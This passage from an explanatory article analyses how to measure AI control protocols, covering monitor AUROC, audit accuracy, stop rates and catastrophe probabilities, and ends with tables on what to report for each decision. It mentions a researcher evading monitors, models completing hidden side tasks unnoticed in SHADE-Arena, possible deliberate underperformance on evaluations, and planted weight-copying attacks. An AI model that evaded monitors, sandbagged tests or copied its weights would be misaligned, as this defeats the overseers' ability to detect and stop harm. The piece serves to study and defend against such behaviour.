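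How safe a protocol looks can depend on who attacks it. METR (2026) reports that in an earlier exercise, a researcher standing in for the AI got past Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. But METR judged that this would be very hard for current models, whose planning the monitors can often read.

A safety case can rely on a model's limited capabilities as long as that assumption is explicit, but the argument no longer holds once models improve. Anthropic's April document includes results from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. In runs with long written reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic considers this low in absolute terms. But if each of an agent's attacks independently had a 3.8% chance of succeeding despite the protocol, ten attempts would give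 a 32% probability of catastrophe. The true rate could also be higher than measured, because Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

A clean record in use also doesn't show how much of the safety came from the protocol and how much from the adversary it faced. When METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR (2026) added that it was more confident in this because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

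Such a record mostly changes the estimate of whether the agent is hostile. Suppose, as in the first example of this kind, that there is a 5% chance that the agent is hostile, and that a hostile agent causes a catastrophe with probability 20% a month. After three months without a catastrophe, the chance that the agent is hostile falls to about 2.6%. The 20% does not change, because an agent that didn't attack never tested the protocol. If a hostile agent would wait for a better opportunity, the chance that the agent is hostile should fall by less than this.

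### Which part to improve

Tests of single components are much easier to repeat than tests of the whole protocol. Whenever the company changes the monitor, it can rescore the same runs overnight and compare the result with last month's to see whether the monitor improved. Testing the whole protocol with a planted attack takes up a place in the audit queue and the time of everyone who responds, and the result applies to one adversary and one version of the protocol.

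However, only the end-to-end test shows whether the parts work together as the calculation assumes. It makes sense to use component scores for everyday engineering and to run the end-to-end test before a deployment, after any major change and when switching to a more capable agent. If the results conflict, the company should trust the end-to-end result and use the record for each stage to find which number was wrong.

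The choice of components matters too. In a plan published in June 2026, Google DeepMind proposed three measures for its monitoring of AI agents, which Diario TI lists as coverage, detection and response time. These correspond to three of the four factors in the stop rate. The fourth, audit accuracy, is the lowest in the running example, and DeepMind's measures leave it out unless the detection figure includes the reviewers' verdicts.

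The next table changes one factor at a time, starting from the illustrative stop rate of 0.30. It uses the textbook model for the monitor, and the last two columns assume that a stop ends the deployment.

| Change | Stop rate | Catastrophe probability, one success is enough | Catastrophe probability, ten steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 70% | 2.8% |
| Audit budget from 1% to 2% | 0.32 | 68% | 2.1% |
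| Coverage from 90% to 100% | 0.33 | 67% | 1.8% |
| AUROC from 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.35 | 65% | 1.3% |
| Timely response from 80% to 100% | 0.37 | 63% | 1.0% |
| Audit accuracy from 50% to 70% | 0.42 | 58% | 0.4% |

Increasing the share of attacks that auditors recognise from 50% to 70% adds more to the stop rate than raising the monitor's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.999. The higher AUROC means that a random harmless run outscores a random attack once in 1,000 pairs instead of once in 100, and it raises the catch rate from 83% to 98%.

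This is because the factors multiply, so raising any one of them by a fifth raises the stop rate by a fifth. The smallest factor has the most room to grow. If the company raised the AUROC to 0.999 and audit accuracy to 70%, the stop rate would reach 0.49.

The table doesn't include the drawbacks of these changes. Better auditing may leave auditors time for fewer runs, and if they recognise more attacks only because they judge more runs to be attacks, they would also halt more honest work. A better monitor, once built, has neither drawback.

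None of these changes helps much if the company only blocks attacks. When there are ten attempts and one success is enough, the probability of catastrophe stays above 99.9% in every row.

By the same calculation, the next number to measure is the auditors' accuracy. If the company has 100 test results for its auditors and knows their accuracy only to within ten points, the stop rate could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.36. A perfect monitor with auditors at 50% would also achieve 0.36. Measuring the monitor's AUROC to a third decimal place is a waste of effort until the company knows more about its auditors.

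### Reporting the result

The results for the running example could be reported in a few sentences: "Our security team planted 50 attacks, each an attempt to copy the weights in one run, and the protocol stopped 15. We withdraw the agent after the first confirmed attack. If the agent attacks during the month, we estimate a probability of about 70% that a copy leaves the network, with a range of 55% to 82% from sampling error alone. An agent that chose its attacks better than our team did would succeed more often." Nobody should approve this deployment, and the report makes the reason clear. The same protocol's monitor has an AUROC of 0.99, but a reader given only that figure could not tell that most of the planted attacks succeeded.

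The company also has to report how much the protocol disrupts useful work. Pausing every flagged run for four hours delays honest tasks by almost 4,000 hours a month in total, and under a strict withdrawal policy a single wrong accusation would end the deployment. Two protocols with the same stop rate can disrupt work by very different amounts, and people are likely to switch off the more annoying one.

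Developers already face this trade-off with safeguards against misuse. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's biology classifiers. Amodei writes that very low false negatives mean significant false positives, despite months of work, and that some competitors advertise their more permissive models. A false-negative rate alone would not show those false positives.

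Different decisions need different figures. An engineer comparing two monitors doesn't need a catastrophe probability, and someone approving a deployment can't do without one.

| Decision | Figures on safety | Figures on lost work |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a monitor | Catch rate at the planned audit budget, for each kind of attack, with the number of test runs; AUROC if the budget is still open; the score of a simple word-count classifier on the same test | Share of harmless runs flagged at the same threshold |
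| Setting an audit budget | Catch rate at several budgets; audit accuracy and the time each audit takes; the split between targeted and random audits | Harmless runs delayed each month, and for how long; auditor hours |
| Approving a deployment | Catastrophe probability for a defined harm, period and adversary, assuming that the system attacks; the stop rate with its range; results of planted attacks, with and without the protocol; what happens after a stop | Honest runs wrongly halted; how often the company would withdraw an honest system |
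| Writing a safety case | Everything needed for approval; the lowest catch rate found for a feasible attack; evidence on whether misses go together; who ran each test, and on which version; how far the result depends on limited capabilities, and when to repeat the tests | The delays and wrong stops in the tested protocol, and evidence that staff will accept them and keep it running unchanged |
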